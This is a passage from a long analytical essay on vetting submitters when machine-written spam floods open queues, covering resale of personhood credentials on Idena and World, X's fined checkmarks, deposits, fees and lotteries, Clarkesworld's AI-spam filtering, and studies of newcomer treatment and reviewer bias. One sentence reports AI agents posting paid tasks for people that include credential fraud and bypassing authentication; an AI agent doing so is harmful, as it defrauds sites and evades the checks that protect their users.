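A pool of 500 accounts now paid for one computer instead of 500. Pool operators could also now close members' accounts and take their locked coins without knowing the members' keys. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while the share of people participating on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

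Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every pool they found signs that someone else used the members' keys, such as accounts acting within moments of each other and rewards flowing to the operator. Payments between pools showed that some had the same owner, which left 23 separate entities. By May 2022 these entities, fewer than 0.6% of those in the network, controlled at least about 40% of its accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out 84 pools with 15 to 100 accounts.

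Ohlhaver and colleagues go further and conclude that most of these participants were "puppets" who did not understand what they had given away. They base this partly on finding no advertising for a key-keeping service and almost no complaints from members, which is weaker evidence than the shared keys. But one operator acts through hundreds of accounts whether or not their owners agreed, so a reader who uses accounts to count people is still misled.

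In one case that may have involved coercion, an Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking the tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

Each open pool on Idena had a single vote, which gave the network some protection from pool operators. People on their own held about 89% of the votes with 27% of the accounts, and they changed the reward system in 2022. A site that limits posts per account would lack this protection, because a pool's accounts would look like hundreds of separate people, each within the limit.

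### The trade in World accounts

World ID, which relies on iris scans, has had to deal with the resale of credentials. In May 2023, before the project's public launch, The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) described a Chinese outlet's report that credentials were on sale for as little as $30. The company acknowledged the problem and outlined measures against it. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* describes an allegation that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs and coins for cash.

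Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described the goods as iris scans, while the other reports refer to accounts. Someone who buys an account can use an existing credential until someone requires the original holder to scan their eye again. A copied scan would help only a buyer who could also fool the scanner.

*Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, alleged in April 2026 that a black market in verified accounts still existed. The company acknowledged the 2023 trade, but this later claim is one person's allegation. None of these reports counts the accounts sold or rented, so they cannot show whether buyers control the accounts of a few hundred of World's nearly 18 million verified people or of a substantial share.

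If each item earns one cent, a $30 account breaks even after 3,000 items and a British phone number after 10. The credential is therefore a serious obstacle to bulk advertising, but a small one to somebody who expects to make $500 from a fraud. The price may also fall, because people who enrolled to receive coins and use no site that asks for the credential lose almost nothing by selling it. $30 is about 42 hours' pay at the Indonesian wage that Ohlhaver and colleagues use.

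### A checkmark that anyone can buy

The social network X, formerly Twitter, once gave blue checkmarks to prominent accounts after confirming who owned them. It now sells the mark by subscription. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission objected that anyone can pay for "verified" status without meaningful checks by the company.

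The Commission imposed the fine on 5 December 2025. It also covers X's advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and came two years after the Commission opened its case (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports the finding that the mark increases users' exposure to scams and impersonation. X and its owner, Elon Musk, appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026 (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*).

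The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not require platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator UKE points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). The Commission objected that X offered a "verification" mark that did not confirm who held the account. A platform could presumably sell a badge marked "subscriber" without misleading anybody.

A fee makes spam more expensive. If a verification mark costs $8 a month, a sender who gains a cent per item must send more than 800 items a month to profit. But the people who gain the most from looking trustworthy, including impersonators, are also the most willing to pay.

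Checks on holders cannot reveal this kind of sale, because the account belongs to the person who paid for it and the issuer has approved it. Issuers of personhood credentials would face a similar temptation if they earned money from each enrolment. A site can drop an issuer it catches selling credentials, but this also shuts out the issuer's honest holders until they enrol elsewhere.

### Deposits and repeated checks

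Idena's locked coins discouraged resale because the seller could cheat the buyer. Some cryptographers have tried to put the seller at risk instead. Porcelli describes a design in which a seller who helps a buyer use a token exposes a secret that the buyer could steal. A second design reveals the owner of a token used too many times in one place. The standard that Porcelli's scheme relies on includes neither design. An older version of the idea forces people who share a credential to also share something valuable, such as access to their money. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this hard to put into practice and adds that locking a credential to a phone doesn't stop the owner from lending the phone.

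A deposit also does little to prevent rental, because the account stays open and the holder expects the deposit back. Someone who signs up only to rent out the account may even let the renter pay the deposit.

Repeated checks make a one-time purchase much less useful because the buyer has to find the original holder for each check. They also lead would-be buyers to hire the holders instead, as happened at Idena. More frequent checks make rental more expensive, but honest members have to take them too. Each month, a daily 15-minute check would cost a renter about $16 per account at the Russian wage and take seven and a half hours of every honest member's time.

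### Matching the face at each use

A site could require the holder to show their face at every login. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that does this without sending the face to the site. At enrolment, a certified machine photographs the applicant and encrypts the data describing the face. Other computers search for a match among the faces already enrolled, and if they find none, a program on a blockchain issues a credential containing a sealed record of the applicant's face. At each login, a second certified device takes a new picture in response to a one-time challenge. The holder's phone or computer then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the face in the new picture is close enough to the sealed one. This took about two seconds in a prototype.

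A buyer who has only the secret keys cannot log in to such a system. The system needs to trust both capture devices, but it doesn't need to trust the phone. An ordinary phone's camera would be much cheaper, but World's white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the project cannot be sure a user's phone runs the right program or supplies a genuine picture.

People who can enrol twice can sell one credential and keep the other. Wang and colleagues tested repeat enrolment with a database of faces whose subjects had deliberately changed their appearance, and 1.8% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone allowed ten tries would have about a 17% chance of succeeding at least once. Their design therefore has staff supervise enrolment and limit the number of attempts.

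Face matching at each use still does not stop rental, because a holder can look into the camera, log in and pass the device to the person paying. The holder has to be present each time, which makes a pool of 500 people harder to run, but still possible if they are gathered in one room.

### Limits, bans and replacement credentials

Since rented credentials pass every check, Porcelli relies mainly on rate limits to contain them. A person who can appear on a site k times in a given period can sell at most k appearances, and each one sold leaves one fewer for the seller. With k = 1, sellers must give up their own place on the site, which is a sacrifice for active members but not for people who never visit.

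In the running example, a project receives 95 bad items and five good ones. Suppose it accepts one item per identity and one sender wants all 95 bad items in the queue.

| Identity the project requires | Cost of one | Cost of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| British phone number | $0.10 | $9.50 |
| US phone number | $0.26 | $24.70 |
| Live test, with a person hired at the Russian wage | $0.55 | $52 |
| World ID, at the lowest reported 2023 price | $30 | $2,850 |

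The maintainer would spend 47.5 hours reading them in every case. A sender who gains one cent per item would lose money even with British numbers, so a strict limit deters ordinary spam. It deters much less when the sender wants to swamp the queue. The price difference between credentials becomes substantial in a large campaign. At one comment per identity, the nearly 18 million fake comments in the 2017 consultation on net neutrality would have required $1.8 million of British phone numbers, or $540 million of World IDs and 18 million people willing to sell them.

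The $0.55 figure is probably too low because it excludes the cost of finding and managing people. It also applies only where wages are low. Porcelli cites a study by Mehta that suggests a higher figure. On a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for people, the tasks included credential fraud and bypassing authentication, at a median payment of $25.

Bans raise the cost of a credential with a lasting tag on each site, because a banned buyer has to find another person. But the sites cannot compare tags, so the buyer can take the same credential to the next site. If m sites accept it and each allows n items before a ban, the purchase is worthwhile when

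g × n × m > P.

If a credential costs $30 and lasts for 20 items on each site, a buyer who earns one cent per item breaks even once 150 sites accept it. Wider acceptance makes a credential more useful to honest holders and also more valuable to buyers.

The issuer could cancel the credential everywhere, but it doesn't know what anyone posts. If issuers and sites could link their records, they would catch more renters, but they could also trace dissidents.

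Some credentials let the holder return to the issuer, prove who they are and get a new key that disables the old one, so a buyer can never be sure of keeping the credential. World's 2026 relaunch lets users replace their keys, which should lower the price of its accounts. Replacement doesn't prevent rental, and it requires some record of which old key to disable. The most private designs avoid keeping such a record.

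### Holders under threat

Someone whose abuser controls their credential could use the same replacement procedure, but only if they can reach the issuer alone and the abuser doesn't notice that the old key has stopped working. If the credential required a deposit, they may also lose money by cancelling it.

Electronic voting researchers have worked on this problem for two decades. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed in 2005 that a voter under pressure should be able to hand over a fake credential that looks exactly like the real one. In later designs, voters enrol in person, alone in a booth, where they can create as many fakes as they like. The system accepts votes cast with a fake but secretly leaves them out of the count. The fakes also discourage buying, because a buyer cannot tell whether a seller has handed over the real credential.

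Ohlhaver and colleagues also warn about a different approach, in which holders prove that they have full control of their own key. The proof shows only that somebody controls the key, and at Idena that was often the operator.

Fake credentials work for voting because the count doesn't show which votes were left out. But a forum publishes its posts, so an abuser or buyer who posts with a fake credential can check from another device whether the message appeared.

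## What newcomers lose

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how well strangers can cooperate when anyone can drop a name and take a new one for free. They proved that such a community has to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, worse than its established members. The argument for vetting sources depends on the harm to the people it shuts out being bearable, and the theorem implies that some of this harm is unavoidable while new names are free.

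### Why free names make every newcomer suspect

The proof uses a game with many rounds. In each round the players pair off at random, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice.

| Your choice | Your points if the other cooperates | Your points if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

Cheating always earns a player one point more than cooperating, but two cooperators do better than two cheats. After each round, a share α of the players leaves permanently and the same number of newcomers joins. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

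If people keep one name for life, they can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. A cheat gains one point now and loses two in the next round, so anyone who will probably still be there loses on average by cheating. Everyone fully trusts newcomers from the start.

If names are free, the cheat avoids the punishment by returning as a newcomer. A community that fully trusts newcomers would let that person gain an extra point in every round, so it has to make a fresh name worth less than a clean record. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues. They cooperate with established members, who cheat them with some probability d. To cancel the gain from cheating and coming back, d must satisfy

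(1 − α) × d × (2 − α) = 1.

The first factor is the chance that the cheat is still playing in the next round. The last factor is the average loss from having a new name when members collect dues. The player loses two points when meeting an established member and one point when meeting another newcomer, whom the player can no longer cheat.

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, d is about 58%. Newcomers then average −0.05 points in their first round, and established members average 1.06 points a round. The average over everyone is

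1 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 0.95.

The community loses only about 5% of what full cooperation would bring, and newcomers bear all of that loss. Newcomers who stay can expect to recover about half of what they lose by cheating later newcomers, but those who take part only once recover nothing.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better than this one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own. The result holds when fewer than 30% of players leave per round, the population is large, and people occasionally cheat by mistake. Without mistakes, everyone could trust newcomers under the threat that a single act of cheating would end all cooperation for good. With mistakes, someone in a large population would soon cheat by accident and end cooperation for everyone.

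The game is only partly like reading submissions. A player has to commit before seeing what the other does, whereas a maintainer can read a patch before merging it and loses half an hour if it is bad. The restrictions on newcomers can therefore be milder, such as a wait or a limit on submissions. But a new name still has to be treated worse than an established name with a clean record, or nobody has a reason to protect their record.

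Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare newcomers. One is an entry fee, which works if everyone values money equally. Suppose instead that a dollar is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one, and that α is again 0.1, so a whole stay is worth about ten points. A fee must be at least $111 to deter the rich player from cheating, but a poor player would pay at most $10. A $10 fee is worth only a tenth of a point to the rich player, so cheating would still be profitable.

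The other remedy is an identifier that each person can take only once in a given community, an early version of the personhood credential. Newcomers who use one can have full trust at once because they can't replace it. Anyone without one is treated as newcomers were before. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their identity, but this was too optimistic, as people have since rented out their Idena accounts.

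### When a first item repays the reading

The earlier rule, that reading pays when the share of good items q exceeds c/v, treats every item as a single transaction. But a good newcomer may come back. If that person returns k times with equally good work, the first reading leads to k further items, each worth v − c after reading time. Reading the first item then pays when

q > c/(v + k(v − c)).

With c at half an hour and v at five hours, the threshold falls quickly.

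| Times a good newcomer returns | Share of good items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 9 | 1.1% |

In the running example, 5% of strangers' items are good, so refusing all strangers makes sense if they never return but is a mistake if the good ones return twice. If the good ones return nine times each, reading all hundred first items takes 50 hours and brings in 25 hours of value at first, then another 202.5 from later work, net of reading time. Reading strangers' work is then worthwhile if at least 1.1% of their first items are good. That threshold rises to 1.8% if only 60% of the later items are good, as with known senders, which is still far below the 10% needed when strangers never return.

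The rule assumes that a bad sender gets only one first contact. If a good newcomer returns nine times, that justifies reading 91 first items, their own and 90 bad ones. Suppose five good and 95 bad strangers arrive each month, and all the rejected ones come back every month under new names. The maintainer then receives 95 bad first items in the first month, 190 in the second and 475 in the fifth. In the fifth month only about 1% of first items are good, just under the threshold of 1 in 91, so the maintainer does better to stop reading items from strangers. A single sender could cause this faster, since 90 British phone numbers cost about $9.

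Feldman and Chuang reached a similar result with a different model in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005). Some players help anyone with a good record and help strangers with probability p. Others, the cheats, never help and change their name after every encounter. The helpers can win only if p is below one half, and they may not win even then. Even after the cheats have died out, the helpers turn away many honest strangers. Feldman and Chuang also found that charging for names can protect players who cooperate at first and then copy their partner, provided a name costs somewhat more than a player gains from cheating once.

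### Hiring strangers at random

In the first-contact rule, k counts only a newcomer's returns to the same reader. Suppose a good newcomer will contribute nine more times, three times to this project and six times to others. Considering strangers is then worthwhile for the maintainer only if more than 2.7% of them are good, but for all the projects together the threshold is 1.1%. If 2% of strangers are good, each maintainer gains by refusing them, but the projects as a group lose.

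An employer who tries out an unknown worker pays for the trial, but other employers can then read the worker's rating and hire the worker if it is good. Pallais (2013) tested this idea in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*. In 2010 she advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours on oDesk, a marketplace for remote work, and 3,767 people who asked for $3 an hour or less applied. She hired 952 of them at random, rated their work publicly from one to five, and compared their later careers with those of the other 2,815.

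In Amanda Pallais's hiring experiment on oDesk, 12% of the applicants who had never had a job on the site and whom she did not hire found work there in the next two months. Among similar applicants who got her job and an ordinary short review, 30% did, and their earnings averaged about $27, compared with about $10 for those she did not hire. The same job and review did not help workers who already had a record. Those workers benefited only from a detailed comment on speed, accuracy and punctuality, which raised their average earnings to $187, compared with $101 with the short review.

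The gain came from the public ratings. While the hired workers were doing the job, other employers could see that they had been hired but could not yet see their ratings, and the workers were no more likely than the rest to get other jobs. Their prospects improved in the week after the ratings appeared.

About 18% of the people she hired neither returned the file nor logged any hours, and 30% of those who returned data got more than a third of the cells wrong. A hire cost her $16.64 on average and raised the worker's earnings by about $20 over two months and $66 over six. An ordinary employer would have had little reason to pay that, because the benefit went to the workers and their next employers.

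The experiment shows that a market can overlook many capable people just because nobody has tried them, but not that the same would happen in a queue of AI-written text. Data entry is easy to check, oDesk's workers had reason to keep their accounts, and none of them could have had a chatbot do the work. Some of the hired workers may also have taken jobs that others would have got, although Pallais found that total employment grew in the job categories her hiring affected most.

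### Good newcomers who do not come back

How often newcomers return depends partly on how they are received. Wikipedia's active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether newcomers had become worse or were being treated worse. They drew 100 new editors at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers who could not see the dates sorted these editors by the edits in their first session, using categories that ranged from vandals to people making valuable contributions. Halfaker and colleagues counted anyone who was at least trying to help as good.

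The share of good newcomers fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006 and then stayed roughly level. In the following year, the share of good newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing two months or more later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover. Each figure is based on fewer than 100 people and could be off by several percentage points, but the fall is too large to be due to chance alone.

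After allowing for the year and for how much people edited at first, the odds that a good newcomer stayed were about 40% lower if their work was undone. Newcomers also became less likely to stay over the years whether or not their edits were undone, so rejection explains only part of the decline. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that software contributed. Programs such as Huggle let an editor approve or reject a stranger's change with one click, and by 2010, 40% of the good newcomers whose edits were undone had been rejected with such tools. When newcomers asked on the discussion page why their change had been removed, Huggle's users replied 7% of the time, while editors who undid changes by hand replied more than half the time.

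Wikipedia judged these people's text quickly, without vetting their identities, and left them to work out the rules. As a result, some didn't return. If the nine returns in the earlier example came from a community that kept 25.6% of its good newcomers, a fall to 11.7% would cut the average to about four and double the threshold for reading a first item to 2.1%. A community that treats newcomers brusquely therefore makes them less worth reading.

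The best measurement of a gate's effect comes from wikis on Wikia, a hosting company now called Fandom. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that had let people edit without an account and then began to require one. Accounts were free and open to anyone. They compared the eight weeks before the switch with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's existing trend.

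| In a typical wiki, per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that stayed | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

Requiring accounts kept out most of the bad edits. But for each bad edit it prevented, the wiki lost six edits that would have stayed. People who already had accounts also made 37% fewer lasting edits, even though the rule changed nothing for them. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that strangers' edits prompt regular members to correct and extend them.

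A lasting edit may be only a comma, so six good edits may be worth less than the trouble of undoing one bad one. The wikis also chose to make the change, and Hill and Shaw had no comparable group of wikis that stayed open. The effect varied too, with lasting edits falling in 86 wikis and rising in 50. Still, the wikis' entry requirement was about as light as one can be, and the rules needed to vet sources are all stricter.

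Nobody has published a comparable study of the gates that open-source projects put up in 2026. Afroz and colleagues provide the nearest figure, a fall in one-time contributors' merge rates for 2025, before most of the new gates. It leaves out people who read the rules and never sent anything, and Hill and Shaw's results suggest that this group could be the larger loss. A project could estimate part of its loss by reading a random sample of the requests that its gate closed automatically.

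### Clarkesworld

The American science fiction and fantasy magazine Clarkesworld was an early example of a publication that had to choose between accepting work from strangers and accepting it only from known senders. Its editor, Neil Clarke, who founded it in 2006, has described the consequences in unusual detail. The magazine accepted stories from anyone all year and occasionally received plagiarised ones, which were easy to spot. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began sending stories written by the chatbot. Most of these people were from outside the science fiction community, drawn by websites and videos that promote writing as easy extra income.

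In February 2023, Clarke reported in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that 38% of that month's submissions to his magazine had led to the sender being banned. More than 50 new submissions arrived on the morning of 20 February, and he closed the magazine to submissions. By then it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, he said in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023).

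Clarke considered most of the measures that supporters of vetting propose. Editors, he wrote, might accept only invited work, open private submissions to a narrower set of "known" authors, ban whole regions, or refuse people who hide their location. He worried that these measures would create more barriers for new and international authors, and added: "Short fiction needs these people." He also rejected alternatives that would have kept the magazine open but hurt writers. Detectors were unreliable, he said in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), printed submissions were not practical, and "Pay-to-submit sacrifices too many legit authors." He could not wait long for a better idea because the magazine kept few accepted stories in reserve, he said in MetaStellar's *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam temporary stops accepting submissions*.

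The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld reopened submissions in March 2023 to everyone except the people its editor, Neil Clarke, had banned. A program Clarke wrote now checks each story for patterns he doesn't disclose, and it changes as spammers change their methods. Stories that look suspicious go into a separate queue that only he reads, and the magazine's other first readers see the rest. If he is certain that a machine wrote a story, he bans the author. If he is only 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author to check more closely next time. If he finds that the program was wrong, he returns the story to the ordinary queue. The magazine has published some of these stories.

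According to *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026), the magazine received 14,805 submissions from 133 countries in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 more a month than the year before, but suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so the number of other submissions hardly changed. Only 179 stories, or 1.2%, reached the second round. A maintainer with a 10% threshold would have closed such a queue. A magazine can keep it open because a reader can drop a weak story after a page, and because an unknown writer may go on to send good work for years.

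The separate queue protects the attention of Clarke's colleagues by moving the extra work to him, but it does not save time. He compares it to a pressure valve. It has kept the magazine open through surges much worse than the one that closed it in 2023. A falsely suspected author may wait a few hours to a couple of weeks longer.

The magazine refuses stories translated by a language model, which shuts out writers who can't write in English or pay a translator. It used to open briefly to submissions in other languages, which Clarke says produced very good results, but dealing with AI has interrupted this. He also rejects doubtful cases without much research, so an honest author whose style resembles a chatbot's may be rejected without a fair reading and never learn why. Clarke says none of the stories he rejected on suspicion in 2025 was good enough to advance, but he was judging stories he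 already suspected.

Other magazines limit when writers can submit. Strange Horizons planned three openings for 2025 and capped them at 1,000, 300 and 500 stories. It urged authors to submit promptly, and the first opening began at 9 a.m. GMT, when most Americans were asleep. Such caps favour people who follow the magazine closely and can be at a computer at the right hour. Clarke predicted in 2023 that limited windows would bring only a short reprieve. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* supports his prediction, since a two-week window drew 2,800 stories and the editors called AI a big reason for the number.

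### Who pays for each remedy

Every way of keeping a door open to strangers costs somebody something.

| Remedy | What an honest newcomer gives up | What the reader gives up | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation with a small quota | Speed | Time to read something from every new name | Many new names |
| Random sampling | The certainty of a reading | A fixed number of hours | Many new names, which crowd the draw |
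| Refundable deposit | Use of the money, and sometimes the money | Time to judge each case and settle disputes | Senders who gain more than the deposit |
| Fee | The money | Good senders who won't or can't pay | Senders who gain more than the fee |
| Blind review | Nothing | Time to read everything | Sheer volume |

**Probation** is the mildest burden to place on newcomers. For example, a newcomer may have only one item awaiting review at a time until the reader has accepted two. This hardly affects people who send one good item, but it delays those who would have sent twenty. The reader's workload still depends on the number of new names, so a spammer with 90 accounts gets 90 items read. Probation therefore works only if names are hard or expensive to get, or if newcomers also have to wait.

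The discussion site MetaFilter sets three barriers for new members. *Deliberate Barriers to User Participation on MetaFilter*, by Pileggi, Morrison and Bruckman, describes a one-time charge of $5, a one-week wait and a minimum of three comments before a member may start a discussion on the front page. Full members may start only one there every 24 hours. A spammer pays $5 and waits a week to post one advertisement, which moderators can then delete.

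**Fees** are easy to run, and on MetaFilter a fee replaced limits that were worse for newcomers. The site had capped new memberships and at one point stopped them altogether. Its founder, Matt Haughey, introduced a $5 charge in November 2004 after seeing a member sell an invitation for $100, and more people joined that month than in any other. Pileggi and colleagues later asked members why they had paid, but did not survey people who had decided not to. Among the 123 usable answers, the most common reason was wanting to ask or answer questions in the site's advice section.

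A $5 charge is trivial for most Americans but almost seven hours' pay at the Indonesian wage that Ohlhaver and colleagues used. Whether people pay once or every time also matters. If Clarkesworld charged $5 per submission, writers would together pay about $413 for each story that reached the second round. The magazine pays 14 cents a word, according to The Grinder, a listing of fiction markets, so a 4,000-word story earns $560 if it sells. Clarke's objection to charging looks sound on those figures.

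Refundable deposits seem fairer, because honest senders get their money back. Suppose the deposit is $5, and the reader keeps it from 90% of spammers and, by mistake, from 2% of honest senders. An honest sender then loses ten cents on average and a spammer $4.50. The deposit would have to exceed about $11 to deter a false vulnerability report with a one in ten chance of a $100 reward.

It is hard to decide when to keep the money. About 85% of the reports curl received in early 2026 were not confirmed vulnerabilities, and keeping the deposit on all of them would mostly punish honest mistakes. Keeping it only for dishonesty or carelessness means judging the sender's intentions, which takes longer than judging the report. Pallais adds that employers rarely ask new workers for such bonds partly because whoever holds the money gains by reporting poor work. Giving forfeited deposits to charity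 would remove that incentive. Friedman and Resnick's objection would remain, because someone has to rule on disputes and people online often distrust any central authority.

**Random sampling** limits the time a reader spends without asking newcomers for money or contacts. A maintainer with ten hours a month for strangers can draw 20 of the 100 items at random. On average one of them is good, and if its author returns nine times it is worth 45.5 hours. The maintainer can also see from the samples whether strangers' work is getting better or worse. But about a third of the time a draw of 20 will contain no good item, so one bad month isn't a good reason to give up.

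A lottery makes newcomers wait. With a 20% chance each month, about one honest newcomer in four would still be unread after six months. If a spammer adds 900 names to the draw, the maintainer still reads for only ten hours, but each newcomer's chance drops to 2%. A fair lottery therefore has to limit each person to one entry, which brings back the problem of credentials. A magazine that caps submissions could easily switch to a lottery by accepting stories for a week and drawing 1,000 of them instead of taking the first 1,000.

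**Blind review** hides the author's name from the reader, so that an unknown writer competes on equal terms with a famous one. Newcomers don't have to do anything extra, but the reader has just as many submissions to get through. Blind review also conflicts with vetting sources, which requires knowing who the sender is. An editor could still use both in sequence by admitting strangers' stories by lottery, adding those of known authors, and having colleagues read them all without names.

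## What incumbents and list-keepers gain

A fee, a lottery or a waiting period burdens newcomers but not people who are already known. Some of that advantage is fair, because known people earned it with good work and the prospect of losing it keeps them careful. They become entrenched when they keep the advantage after the quality of their work declines. The argument for vetting sources depends on known senders doing better work than strangers, but their work can easily seem better because it is read more favorably.

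### Two equally good senders

Suppose 60% of both Ada's and Bo's patches are good. A maintainer starts newcomers at a score of 0.05, as in the earlier example, and opens an item only if its sender scores above 0.10. The maintainer happens to open one of Ada's patches anyway. It is good, and her score rises to 0.37. The maintainer then reads her next ten patches, six of which are good, and her score reaches 0.55. Bo also sends ten patches, but nobody opens them, so his score stays at 0.05.

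Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, because an early lead brings opportunities that widen the lead. Merton described it in 1968 in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, using Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work, though they themselves benefited from the pattern. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he again acknowledged that Zuckerman should have been a co-author of the first paper.

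Merton expected the effect to grow with the volume of publications, because readers with too much to read look for cues, including the author's reputation. He cited a study in which the author's identity accounted for 15% to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. Readers also study a famous author's paper more carefully and so get more out of it, which seems to confirm that they chose well.

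He also suspected a "ratchet effect", in which scientists who have become eminent rarely fall far below that level. Ada's score shows how this can happen. If she starts sending only bad, unchecked patches from a coding agent, the maintainer will have spent 29 hours reading 58 of them by the time her score drops to 0.10, and still won't have read Bo's.

### One manuscript, three title pages

Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and reviewers favour famous names. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues measured this favouritism with a single finance manuscript. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only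 Inoua's, and some no name. The manuscript was not online, so they could not look up the authors.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These figures come from 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the names could not influence who agreed to review. If a journal consults two reviewers and goes ahead only when neither recommends rejection, the same paper passes about 12% of the time with Inoua listed as the author, 27% with no author listed and 60% with Smith listed.

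Other researchers saw a name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when it appeared to be Smith's, and 28.5% when it appeared to be Inoua's. Those who agreed despite the unknown name wrote milder reports. In this group, the paper did not do significantly worse under Inoua's name than it did anonymously, though it still did much better under Smith's.

The experiment covers one paper in one field, and few senders on anyone's allowlist are as famous as a Nobel laureate. The reviewers knew they were in a study of peer review, but not what it compared. Smith, Inoua and the journal's editor co-wrote the study, but the team registered its hypotheses beforehand, and an assistant and one other author handled the data until they had removed the reviewers' identities.

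### Five hundred conference papers

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 papers submitted to WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. The papers' authors differed in fame by ordinary amounts. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names, and assigned two reviewers from each group to each paper. The study measured a paper's quality by the average score from the two reviewers who saw no names.

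Among papers of equal measured quality, the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance were 1.63 times as high if an author was famous in the field, 1.58 times as high if one was from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if one was from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper with a 30% chance of a favourable review would therefore have a 41% chance with a famous author and a 47% chance with an author from one of those companies. Reviewers who did not see the names gave about the same average scores, so seeing them seems to have shifted approval from some papers to others without making reviewers more generous overall.

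Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to read. Those who saw authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The scores may therefore partly reflect which reviewers chose which papers. The experiment ended before the reviewers' discussions, so it cannot show whether the names changed which papers were accepted.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, raised a more serious objection. Suppose that top universities submit better papers on average, and that a paper from a top university and one from elsewhere get the same score from reviewers who saw no names. Two reviewers give only a noisy measure of quality, so the top university's paper is probably somewhat better than its score and the other somewhat worse. Even fair reviewers who saw the names would then prefer the top university's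 paper, and the test would report a bias. In simulations without any bias, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time could give them more than half the time. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the WSDM finding was wrong. Their objection does not apply to Huber and colleagues' experiment, because every reviewer there judged the same manuscript.

### What a name tells a careful reader

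If known authors' work is better on average, a fair reader shouldn't ignore the name, because a single reading is unreliable. The best estimate of an item's quality combines the reader's score with the average for that kind of sender:

estimate = group average + r × (score − group average).

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from differences between readers. At WSDM, the scores of two reviewers who saw no names correlated at 0.38, so r is about 0.38 for one reading. With n readings, the share rises to nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

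Suppose that papers by known authors are, on average, half a standard deviation better than papers by unknown authors. If a paper by a known author and one by an unknown author get the same score, the known author's paper deserves a higher estimate of quality, by 0.5 × (1 − r) standard deviations, where r is the reliability of the score.

| Readers | r | What the name adds, in standard deviations |
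|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

An author's name is most useful to a reader who skims each item once, as an overloaded maintainer does. Such a reader would choose worse items to read if they ignored the name.

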